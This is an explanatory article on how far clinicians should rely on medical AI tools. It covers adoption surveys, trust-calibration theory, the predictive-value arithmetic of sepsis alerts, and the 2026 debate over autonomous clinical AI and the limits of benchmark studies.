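# Trust calibration in clinical AI: how far to rely on medical AI systems, and how harm from relying too much would be detected

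## Clinical AI tools and what it means to trust them the right amount

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help clinicians, and increasingly patients, work out what is wrong with someone and what to do about it. It includes programs that read X-rays, scores that estimate which hospital patients are about to get worse, systems that write up a consultation from a recording, and chatbots that answer medical questions. Some of these programs are very accurate at some tasks, but none is right every time, so users have to decide case by case whether to accept the output, check it, change it or ignore it. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system has been shown to be for that task and type of case. Patients can be harmed when a doctor trusts a system too much and accepts a wrong answer, or trusts it too little and rejects a right one.

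### The kinds of tool

The most established tools analyze medical images. Given a scan, a tissue slide or a photograph, they mark a suspicious area, provide a measurement or suggest a finding, which a radiologist or pathologist normally weighs before writing the report. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, counts more than 1,200 clinical AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared as medical devices, most of them for imaging. According to the same report, 90% of US health systems have some kind of imaging AI.

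Risk scores instead use data from the electronic health record. A sepsis alert, for example, uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and history to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It fires when the estimate crosses a threshold, and a nurse or doctor then has to respond. Many of these scores come built into the record software. Angus and colleagues note that hospitals may see the cost of switching one on as modest, and that some scores have fallen outside the FDA's oversight. Image readers and risk scores are both forms of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or risk scores about a particular patient.

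AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and turn it into a draft note, often with billing codes. Some also propose diagnoses or treatments. The clinician is supposed to read the draft and sign it. Scribes can cause harm even though they look like clerical tools, because the next doctor to see the patient will make decisions from the note.

Knowledge tools answer typed questions. The best known in the United States is OpenEvidence, a chatbot for health professionals released in 2023, according to Philip and Kurian (2026) in *OpenEvidence*, a short review for medical librarians. A doctor describes a patient or asks about a drug, and the tool returns a summary with links to journal articles and guidelines. It is free to licensed clinicians and funded by advertising from drug and device companies, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot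 for treatment advice* (2026). At least formally, the decision stays with the doctor. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), citing NBC News, quotes the company's legal notice as saying that the service is not meant to be a diagnostic platform or to replace professional judgement.

A few systems act with little supervision. The standard example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. A camera photographs the retina, the software grades the picture, and the patient gets a referral or an all-clear without an eye specialist looking at the image first. Consumer tools have the least supervision, since their use may not involve a clinician. They include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which more than 40 million Americans a day ask about health, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported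 in Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*.

### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72% said they had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The more widely quoted figure is 81%, from the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, but it includes the 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers. The 72% figure is therefore the better measure of use, though it is self-reported. The list of applications physicians could tick also grew from 15 to 17 after the previous survey, so the rise is probably a little less steep than it looks.

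Other surveys found lower rates of use. Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, found 63% among its members in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. The highest figure for any specialty was 64% and the next was 61%, so the overall 63% presumably covers only part of the sample or the period. In a survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries by the publisher Elsevier, 49% said they use an AI tool for work, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*.

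Most of what the American physicians described sounds like reading and paperwork, but it may include a good deal of clinical decision-making, because a doctor who asks for a summary of the evidence often has a patient in mind. In the American Medical Association survey, 39% used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. For discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes the figure was 30%, and for summarising charts it was 28%. Only 17% selected "assistive diagnosis".

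A study in JAMA used OpenEvidence's logs to examine how about 950,000 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used the tool between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, with diagnosis at 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own field. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, and that clinicians with under ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, against 29.9 for those with twenty years or more. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the work. The logs are still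 better evidence of use than a survey would be, but they do not show whether the answers were right or what clinicians did with them.

### Trust is one thing and reliance another

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well in a given situation, while reliance is what the person does with its output. The two often rise and fall together, and people who sell clinical AI have an interest in treating them as the same. In a July 2026 statement, OpenEvidence (2026) described a randomised study of 101 US physicians in which one group could consult any tool they liked. That group used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI chatbots combined in 19.8%. The company called this a leading indicator of "revealed preference and physician trust". The newspaper column *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (Avvenire, 2026) criticises a similar remark by the company's founder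 for treating a product's spread as proof of its worth.

The column's argument is stronger, because a doctor can use a tool heavily while relying on it rather little. She may open it because it is free, quick and already on her phone, and she may check every citation even if she opens it forty times a month. In Elsevier's survey, only 37% of respondents called AI tools trustworthy, and in the United States only 19% did. Yet 72% of American physicians use AI, which implies that most users work with tools of a kind they would not vouch for. The comparison is rough because the two surveys drew on different samples and Elsevier's included nurses, but the gap between use and trust is probably too large for sampling alone to explain.

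The distinction comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories, done well before medicine had much to automate. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into four categories: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make bad decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse is the fault of designers and managers, who automate a task without considering how it affects the people who work alongside the automation. A hospital that switches on an alert because it costs little, and leaves the nurses to cope with it, would arguably be an example of abuse.

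Clinicians over-rely on an AI tool when they accept output they should have rejected or checked, and under-rely on it when they reject or ignore correct output that would have improved the decision. Both also happen outside medicine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship went off course and eventually ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

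Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". On their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a machine may not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A tired doctor with thirty patients waiting can also rely on a tool she only half trusts. A change in reliance is therefore weak evidence of a change in trust, and a training course that changes what clinicians think of a tool may not change how they use it.

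Lee and See then ask when trust is appropriate. On a graph of a person's trust against the system's true capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. A person's trust can be near the diagonal on average and still be wrong for individual systems. For example, a doctor might feel the same lukewarm confidence in an excellent image reader and a poor one. Lee and See call this low resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

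Most importantly for medicine, they also argue that people should decide how far to trust a system separately for each function and situation, because a single level of trust for the whole system will usually be wrong for some of them. They call this specificity (the word has a different meaning in diagnostic testing). With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function according to how well it works. With high temporal specificity, the person's trust also changes when circumstances change the system's capability.

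OpenEvidence scored 100% on the US medical licensing examination but under 45% on a set of harder medical questions, according to an unpublished study reported by NBC News and relayed by Boing Boing. This evidence is thin, because outsiders cannot judge the harder questions without the paper. If the result is roughly right, a doctor who formed her opinion of the tool on textbook matters would trust it far too much on difficult cases, which are the ones she is most likely to ask about. Two systems can also differ on the same task. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence a set of written cases that other researchers had already put to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's assistant for consumers. ChatGPT Health had rated 51.6% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were, while OpenEvidence tended to err towards caution. How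 far to trust a chatbot's judgment of urgency therefore depends on which chatbot it is.

General wariness does not replace this kind of discrimination. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. This result comes from one condition in one laboratory study. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust up and down. If so, telling clinicians to be suspicious of AI in general would not teach them to make those adjustments.

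### Measuring how often a tool is right

Matching trust to reliability requires a measure of reliability, and accuracy alone is too crude. Suppose a sepsis alert runs on 1,000 hospital patients, 50 of whom have sepsis (invented but plausible numbers).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Both measures start from the diagnosis, which the nurse at the bedside doesn't know. When she gets an alert, she wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

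A tool with respectable sensitivity and specificity can be wrong in seven out of ten alerts because healthy patients vastly outnumber septic ones. A small error rate among the many healthy patients produces more alerts than a high detection rate among the few septic ones. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same tool produces 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a predictive value of 67%. Where only 10 in 1,000 have it, the tool produces 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the predictive value falls to about 7%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, which makes the problem worse. A nurse who moves from the 67% unit to the 7% unit and trusts the alerts as much as before will rely on them far too heavily, through no fault of her own.

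Parasuraman and Riley had seen the pattern in other industries. They wrote that false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often arise because nobody considered how rare the condition is when setting the trade-off between alarms and misses. Angus and colleagues mention a medical example, a sepsis alert that spread without prior peer-reviewed evaluation and turned out to have high rates of both missed cases and false alarms.

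### What each error costs

In an ordinary case of over-reliance, a cyclist comes to an emergency department at night with a sore wrist after a fall, and fracture-detection software finds nothing on the X-ray. The doctor would otherwise have pressed on the base of the thumb to check the scaphoid, a small wrist bone whose fractures often don't show on early X-rays, but instead sends him home with painkillers. The scaphoid is broken and may not heal without a splint, and months later he may need surgery or have arthritis. The software may have an excellent record on fractures overall and a poor one on this bone, which is an example of Lee and See's functional specificity. The doctor has made an omission error, missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Acting on a wrong recommendation is a commission error. Researchers have studied both in experiments on automation bias, the tendency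 to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

The figures in the table can also illustrate under-reliance. A junior doctor has answered four sepsis alerts since the evening, all of them false. The fifth is for a woman two days out from bowel surgery who looked well at eight o'clock, and he dismisses it from his phone. Hers is one of the 40 true alerts. She should have had antibiotics at midnight but doesn't get them until six, when her blood pressure has fallen. The doctor was right that most alerts are false, but wrong to conclude that he could ignore this one. A predictive value of 30% doesn't justify giving antibiotics to every flagged patient, but it means that a flagged patient's chance of sepsis is nearly one in three instead of one in twenty, which is high enough to justify going to examine her.

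## Wachter's argument and the dispute over how good medical AI already is

How far a doctor should rely on an AI tool depends on how good the tool is, and in 2026 well-known American physicians publicly disagreed about that. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wants hospitals to introduce AI in stages, starting where mistakes do little damage. In August, four authors argued in JAMA that AI working alone may soon give better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI. Both sides think the technology is very capable, and they disagree mainly about what existing tests prove and how much of medicine they cover.

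### An optimist who wants to go slowly

Wachter is a hospital doctor whose 2015 book about medical computing, *The Digital Doctor*, was gloomy. His new book, *A Giant Leap*, came out in February 2026 and is much more hopeful. A month earlier, the New York Times ran his essay telling readers to "stop worrying and let AI help save your life", as quoted by Health Populi.

Wachter also uses the technology himself. In *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), a KevinMD podcast interview, he says that he and all his residents take questions from ward rounds to OpenEvidence. He could always look up the usual dose of a blood thinner in a reference work, but not what to do for an 82-year-old with a clot in the lung, a bleed three years ago and failing kidneys. OpenEvidence gives him an answer similar to the one he would expect from a colleague.

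Wachter argues that health care needs AI. He told Tradeoffs (2026) that health care has met each new demand by hiring more people, but can no longer afford them or, in many cases, find them. He often cites a study which found that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to provide all the recommended preventive care. He therefore thinks AI should be compared with what many patients would otherwise have, which is a month's wait or a Google search.

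Wachter next draws on a failure he wrote about in 2015. Hospitals expected electronic records to transform care, but they bought "big digital storage cabinets", and few reorganised the work or paid people to analyse the data. Until recently, perhaps 20 of UCSF's roughly 30,000 staff did such analysis, while the Atlanta Braves baseball team, where his son works, has about 20 out of 500. Wachter thinks this kind of reorganisation often takes a decade or two, however good the software is.

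Wachter also considers trust scarce. The public already has a low opinion of AI companies, and doctors and nurses who feared for their jobs would seize on a single bad outcome. He worries most about a high-profile error in which AI kills somebody, which he thinks could set the field back five years, though that figure is his guess and he offers no data for it. He therefore wants hospitals to begin with tasks such as drafting notes and summarising charts, and to build a "reservoir of trust" before AI takes on diagnosis and treatment. His model is the AI scribe. One study found that scribes cut documentation time by only 5 to 10 percent, but doctors love them and a mistake in a note is seldom catastrophic.

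Wachter told Health Populi that AI is now smarter than he is, though not perfect, and that patients might safely get treatment for high blood pressure or a urinary infection from AI without seeing a doctor. But he worries that people will trust it too much because it seems so human. He also passes on a question from Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, who asks whether it is fair for a doctor to be sued for missing an AI's error after seeing it get the previous 20 cases right.

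Wachter's criticism of the companies is fairly mild. In the KevinMD interview he says they are getting "a little bit more hubristic about pitching themselves as AI doctors", and he expects some patients to be harmed by using chatbots instead of the health system. He seems to be criticizing how they market to patients, not accusing them of misstating what their systems can do. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who also calls himself an AI optimist, is blunter. In *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* (Hiltzik, 2026), he says that companies are competing furiously to be first with an app for patients "even if it's not quite ready yet", and that the products need much tighter testing.

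### How far the Waymo comparison transfers

Wachter's example of trust earned properly is Waymo, the driverless taxi company. He rides in a Waymo about once a week in San Francisco and sometimes naps in the back. He points out that carmakers worked up to this, starting with cruise control and automatic braking and then driving millions of miles with a person at the wheel in case something went wrong. His counterexample is Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned. By his account, one of its cars ran over a woman and nearly killed her, and the company was out of business within a year.

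The story supports a gradual start better than it supports the fear of a five-year setback. The accident ended Cruise but evidently not Waymo, which still drives Wachter around the same city, so the example doesn't show that a whole field fails when one company does. People may be able to punish one company and still trust another, though this could be harder in medicine, because a patient who reads that "AI" killed someone may not know which system her own hospital uses.

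A bigger difficulty is that medical errors are hard to see. When a driverless car hits someone, people at the scene know right away, and there is little doubt about which car did it. But suppose an AI tool tells a doctor that a woman's breathlessness is probably asthma, when she has a clot in her lung. She may recover anyway, go to a different hospital, or die at home a week later of what looks like a heart attack. The doctor who accepted the advice may never hear about it. Even if someone finds the clot, it is hard to say whether a doctor without the tool would have found it sooner. A million accepted answers without a complaint is much weaker evidence of safety than a million miles without a crash, because errors don't reliably lead to complaints.

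The comparison with a safety driver is also imperfect. Engineers can study the recording after a safety driver grabs the wheel and usually work out whether the driver or the car was right, but when a doctor overrides an AI tool, the record shows that they disagreed, and often nobody finds out which was wrong. There is also no good figure for doctors' own error rate to compare the AI with. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and one of the JAMA authors, admitted to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, only that they often do.

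The reservoir of goodwill Wachter describes may help AI survive a scandal, which is what he wants it for, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the next tool deserves trust. Experience with automatic braking is partly experience of the final task, driving, but writing up a consultation isn't part of diagnosing in the same way. Lee and See's point about functional specificity applies here. If three good years with a scribe make a hospital readier to trust the same vendor's diagnostic tool, the hospital's trust has grown without any evidence about diagnosis.

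A publicised death is also a poor measure of safety. In an invented example, doctors make 40 fatal errors per million consultations when working alone and 20 when using an AI tool. One of those 20 reaches the newspapers, hospitals switch the tool off, and 20 more people die per million consultations than if they had kept it. Wachter fears this kind of under-reliance. If the tool instead raised the number to 60, the extra 20 deaths would be scattered over many hospitals, each would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and doctors would carry on using the tool. This second case is at least as dangerous, and a comparison with cars makes it easy to overlook.

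The order of events does transfer, with a long supervised period before an unsupervised one. But people can learn from the supervised period only if someone finds out what happened to the patients.

### The case for AI without the doctor

Emanuel wrote the JAMA article "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at Penn; Neal Khosla, who runs the online primary care company Curai Health; and Neal's father, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the JAMA article's reasoning and main evidence.

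The authors begin by claiming that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, already match or beat doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They rely mainly on four studies.

- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's system AMIE above the doctors it was compared with. For drawing out the patient's complaint, 97% of its ratings were favourable, against 50% for the doctors.
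- OpenAI's model o3 put the right final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
- Microsoft's "diagnostic orchestrator" solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case.
- In a randomised trial from 2023, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Patients under standard care took more than 56.

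These studies differ a good deal in strength. The physicians in Microsoft's comparison worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access, unlike physicians in ordinary practice. The o3 result may understate what current systems can do, because OpenAI has since replaced that model, but a single test can also overstate a model's ability. Buntz (2026), in *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI*, reports that o3 scored 67.8% on a test of how well clinicians revise their opinions when new information arrives, and that the models in that test showed signs of overconfidence. The insulin trial is the best of the four because it had real patients, but it is also the narrowest. A blood sugar reading shows within days whether an insulin dose was wrong, so adjusting insulin avoids the problem of invisible errors that makes diagnosis so hard to judge.

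The authors next argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having a doctor check its work makes the results worse than leaving the AI to itself. They cite reviews of experiments on people working with and without AI, and offer two reasons. First, people tend to distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate, and experts do this most. Second, doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they would need to catch its mistakes.

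Emanuel gave Southwick a short version: if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. The arithmetic is easy to check. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor catches and fixes, and *f* the share of correct answers that the doctor wrongly changes. The doctor's review helps only if

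*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

At Emanuel's figure of 99.9% accuracy, the AI makes one error in 1,000 cases. A doctor who catches that error but also changes 1% of the correct answers to wrong ones removes one error and adds about ten. If the AI is instead wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor catches half of those errors but changes 2% of the correct answers to wrong ones, she removes 50 errors and adds 18, so the total falls from 100 to 68. (All the figures except the 99.9% are invented.) The logic is sound, but whether it justifies removing the doctor depends on how often the AI is wrong in her clinic, and Emanuel's 99.9% was hypothetical.

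The authors also cite chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and programs playing alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams by 2017. However, chess has fixed rules, and the result is clear when the game ends.

They conclude from all this that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They attach serious caveats: most of the evidence comes from simulations, a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, language models still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and no robot can yet deliver a baby. epocrates, a reference service for doctors, quotes their view that better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable".

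### What the critics accept and what they dispute

The critics object mostly to the conclusions drawn from the claim about AI's capability, and some of them accept much of the claim itself. The physician Prasad wrote that it is "absolutely possible" for AI to make some or many medical decisions better than most doctors, and that he would be surprised if anyone disagreed.

The most useful reply, by the physician Sumant Ranji, draws on the history of efforts to improve hospitals. Those efforts often measured processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, on the assumption that better processes would lead to better outcomes, but sometimes they did not. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that most of the evidence for AI also measures processes rather than outcomes. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved how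 clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed.

The Kenyan trial doesn't refute the JAMA article, because it tested AI as an aid to clinicians. Emanuel and his co-authors could reply that the clinicians didn't make good use of the help. The trial does show that a gain on paper can leave patients no better off, and three of the four studies above measured roughly that sort of gain. Topol made a similar point on X, calling AI's superiority over doctors "unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Marcus reports in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?* that Topol's own review found "very little evidence" so far that language models improve health outcomes.

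Emanuel largely grants this. He told Southwick that only a few studies have taken place in real clinical situations, which he blames on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. Regulators will want evidence before they let AI treat patients alone, and researchers cannot easily get that evidence until regulators allow it. But a hospital can run a system silently, record what it would have advised, and compare that with what turned out to be wrong with the patient. Trials are also possible, as the insulin trial shows.

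The American Medical Association objects on different grounds. Its chief executive, John Whyte, conceded that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but said "medicine is not a collection of tasks", according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. In the same week, the association released a framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, that keeps doctors responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to the patient's goals. Whyte also asked, in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. This is a weaker argument, because patients' preferences don't show whether a doctor would treat them better.

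Wachter first responded in a post called "On Straw Men and Doormen", which led to a lively email exchange with all four authors. In a second post, *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will eventually learn to construct an accurate "problem representation" from a messy real case. This is the short statement of what matters that a doctor distils from perhaps a hundred facts, most of them irrelevant. Many doctors had assumed that this skill would stay human. The concession is large because in a written test case someone has usually done much of the distilling already. However, Wachter is talking about the future and doesn't say that current systems can do this.

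Wachter still finds the JAMA article "too techno-optimistic" because he thinks it neglects what doctors offer besides diagnosis and choice of treatment, and that patients will probably continue to value those things. The strength of this objection depends on what patients will pay for, and he has raised doubts about that himself. He asked Health Populi what happens if the human costs $500 and the AI is free, and he told Tradeoffs that basic care may come to resemble coach class on an airplane, safe and convenient but impersonal. He admits that he is "rooting for the humans" and treats this as a bias to test. His disagreement with the article is therefore mostly a forecast about patients, and he says time will tell.

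### Who stands to gain

Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the JAMA article, could make money if readers believe it. Neal Khosla's company sells AI-based primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic, in a furious column, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. The article is an opinion piece, but The Medical Republic complains that a JAMA press release called it a "peer-reviewed study" and that Forbes then reported it as new research. Readers who think JAMA has published a finding will trust it more than they would a forecast by investors.

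The critics have interests too. The American Medical Association represents doctors, whose income and standing depend partly on the belief that patients need them. Wachter is himself a doctor with a book to sell, and Vinod Khosla wrote a blurb for it, so the two sides overlap. Ranji's reply appears on the website of a diagnostic safety centre at UCSF, Wachter's own university. Sharma discloses in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics* that she works for that centre. She questions the JAMA authors' financial incentives. She is similarly sceptical of a paper on the dangers of AI for patients, and asks whether its author, a subspecialist, actually practises primary care.

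An author's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, because it can affect which studies he picks, which comparisons seem fair to him and how boldly he writes the conclusion. But it can't make the claim false. If a stake were enough to refute a claim, it would refute Whyte's reply as well as the Khoslas' argument, along with the claims of most people who know medical AI well, since they either practise medicine or work on AI.

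Checking means going back to the evidence and asking who produced it, what they left out and whether anyone without a stake in the result has found the same thing. It also means giving little weight to anecdotes. Buntz reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a health care event in January 2026 that the company's chatbot had suspected a bacterial infection in his pregnant sister when her doctors thought it was viral. A single success like this is weak evidence of a system's error rate, as the single death that Wachter fears would be.

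Vinod Khosla argued in 2012 that machines would eventually replace 80% of what doctors do, but he gave no date, so his forecast can't yet have failed. By Wachter's account, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would make them unnecessary within five years, yet UCSF now can't hire radiologists fast enough. That is evidence about jobs more than about accuracy, but it is a reason for caution about the date in the JAMA article. The insulin trial's value as evidence doesn't depend on who cites it, because the trial followed real patients to a result that anyone could measure. There is much less evidence for the 2030 forecast, which applies results from simulated cases to clinics, where researchers have so far done few studies.

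## Why test results overstate performance with patients

Most of the evidence in the JAMA article came from simulated patients or published cases. Such results can be accurate and still poorly predict how a system will perform in a clinic. Often someone has already gathered the facts of the case, or the model's training data included the questions. The doctors in the comparison may have worked without their usual tools, and easy cases may have raised the average score. Sometimes only the seller has measured the error rate, and very often nobody has checked whether patients got better.

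Tests of medical AI can be ranked by how much help they give the system. Exam questions give the most, followed by published cases, actors playing patients, real patients under supervision, tests by hospitals that had no part in building the system, and finally randomised trials that track patients' health. Many systems have good results from the first few kinds of test, but few have any results from the last few.

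### Exam questions and published cases

An exam question is usually a vignette, a written patient case whose author has already picked out the facts that matter, so the model doesn't have to do the selection that Wachter's "problem representation" requires. Exam questions also circulate online, so a model may be partly reproducing an answer from its training data.

Researchers can test whether a model reasons through exam questions by changing the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A model that can rule out the remaining options should pick the new one. All six models did worse on the 68 changed questions. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini and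 38 for Llama 3.3.

Bedi and colleagues suspect that the models rely partly on familiar patterns of question and answer. That is probably right, but the altered questions are also harder for people, who have to rule out every other option instead of recognising the right answer. Without doctors' scores on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is specific to language models. Scores fell least for the two models built to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so a buyer would need to repeat the test on the model they plan to buy.

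In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tried to avoid ready-made vignettes by turning 304 case conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step exercise. The player, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it.

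Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis and another of whom objects to expensive tests. Running on OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 79.9% of the cases correctly, at about $2,400 per case in visits and tests. A more expensive version reached 85.5%. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9% at $2,963 per case.

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which Microsoft had kept hidden from its developers. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones, so memorization probably explains little of its score.

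The comparison with physicians is weaker. Microsoft recruited only generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and gave them cases the journal had chosen for being difficult and instructive. It reasonably barred them from outside help, because they could have found the published answers online, but this left them working from memory, for an average of 11.8 minutes per case. A family doctor with a patient like this would normally look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. The AI's fourfold advantage is therefore over doctors working in a way they rarely do. Nori and colleagues call their physician figures a "first-order approximation".

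The simulated patients were also easier to question than real ones. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about this before ordering any tests, was told that the patient had drunk it, and made the diagnosis for $795. On its own, o3 ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The language model holding the case file would always answer MAI-DxO's question truthfully, but a real patient might not.

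None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers couldn't measure false positives. In primary care, where most serious diseases are rare, false positives could easily outnumber true ones, as they did in the sepsis example.

### From actors to real patients

Actors make a harder test than a case file, because the system has to hold a conversation. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), trained actors presented 149 scenarios to Google's AMIE and to primary care physicians, in random order. (The later version, which the JAMA paper cites, has 159.) Everyone communicated by typing, which suits a chatbot, but the physicians weren't used to consulting that way and couldn't hear a patient wheeze or see her wince. Google reports that in a second comparison using actors, published in Nature in 2026, AMIE matched 21 primary care doctors on overall management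 reasoning and beat them on the precision of its plans.

Actors learn their cases beforehand, whereas ordinary patients leave things out and vary in how much medicine they understand. Google Research's *SymptomAI* points out that most existing evaluations fail to capture this. Google therefore also tried AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 adults exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched by video link. The doctor due to see each patient received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

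Eight weeks later, three internists reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 56% of patients, in its top three for 75%, and somewhere in a list of up to seven for 90%. The study's abstract gives only the two higher figures. A list of seven may help a doctor avoid overlooking something, but 44% of patients would have been misled if they had considered only the first suggestion.

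The patients probably also had simpler problems than average, because clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health problems and anyone with more than one main complaint. When most cases are simple, a high average score can hide poor results on the difficult ones, where a doctor would most want help. For example, if 90 of 100 hypothetical patients have simple problems and a system gets 95% of those right, it can get only four of the other ten right and still score about 90% overall.

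For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on a clinician's judgement. That clinician may have read AMIE's list of possible diagnoses first, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses the internists used to score it. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. That influence could explain the difference, but so could milder illness in the patients without a confirming test.

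The same problem affects the comparison between AMIE and the doctors. Raters who didn't know which diagnoses were AMIE's found no significant difference in quality, but the doctors may have used AMIE's output. On the other hand, only the doctors could examine the patients. The raters did find the doctors' management plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in with a remark three times, once to make sure that a patient didn't have an emergency. A hundred conversations are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 without a stop would still happen about one time in twenty. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE helped patients. A randomised study with the health care provider Included Health is under way, according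 to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### Error rates that only the seller has measured

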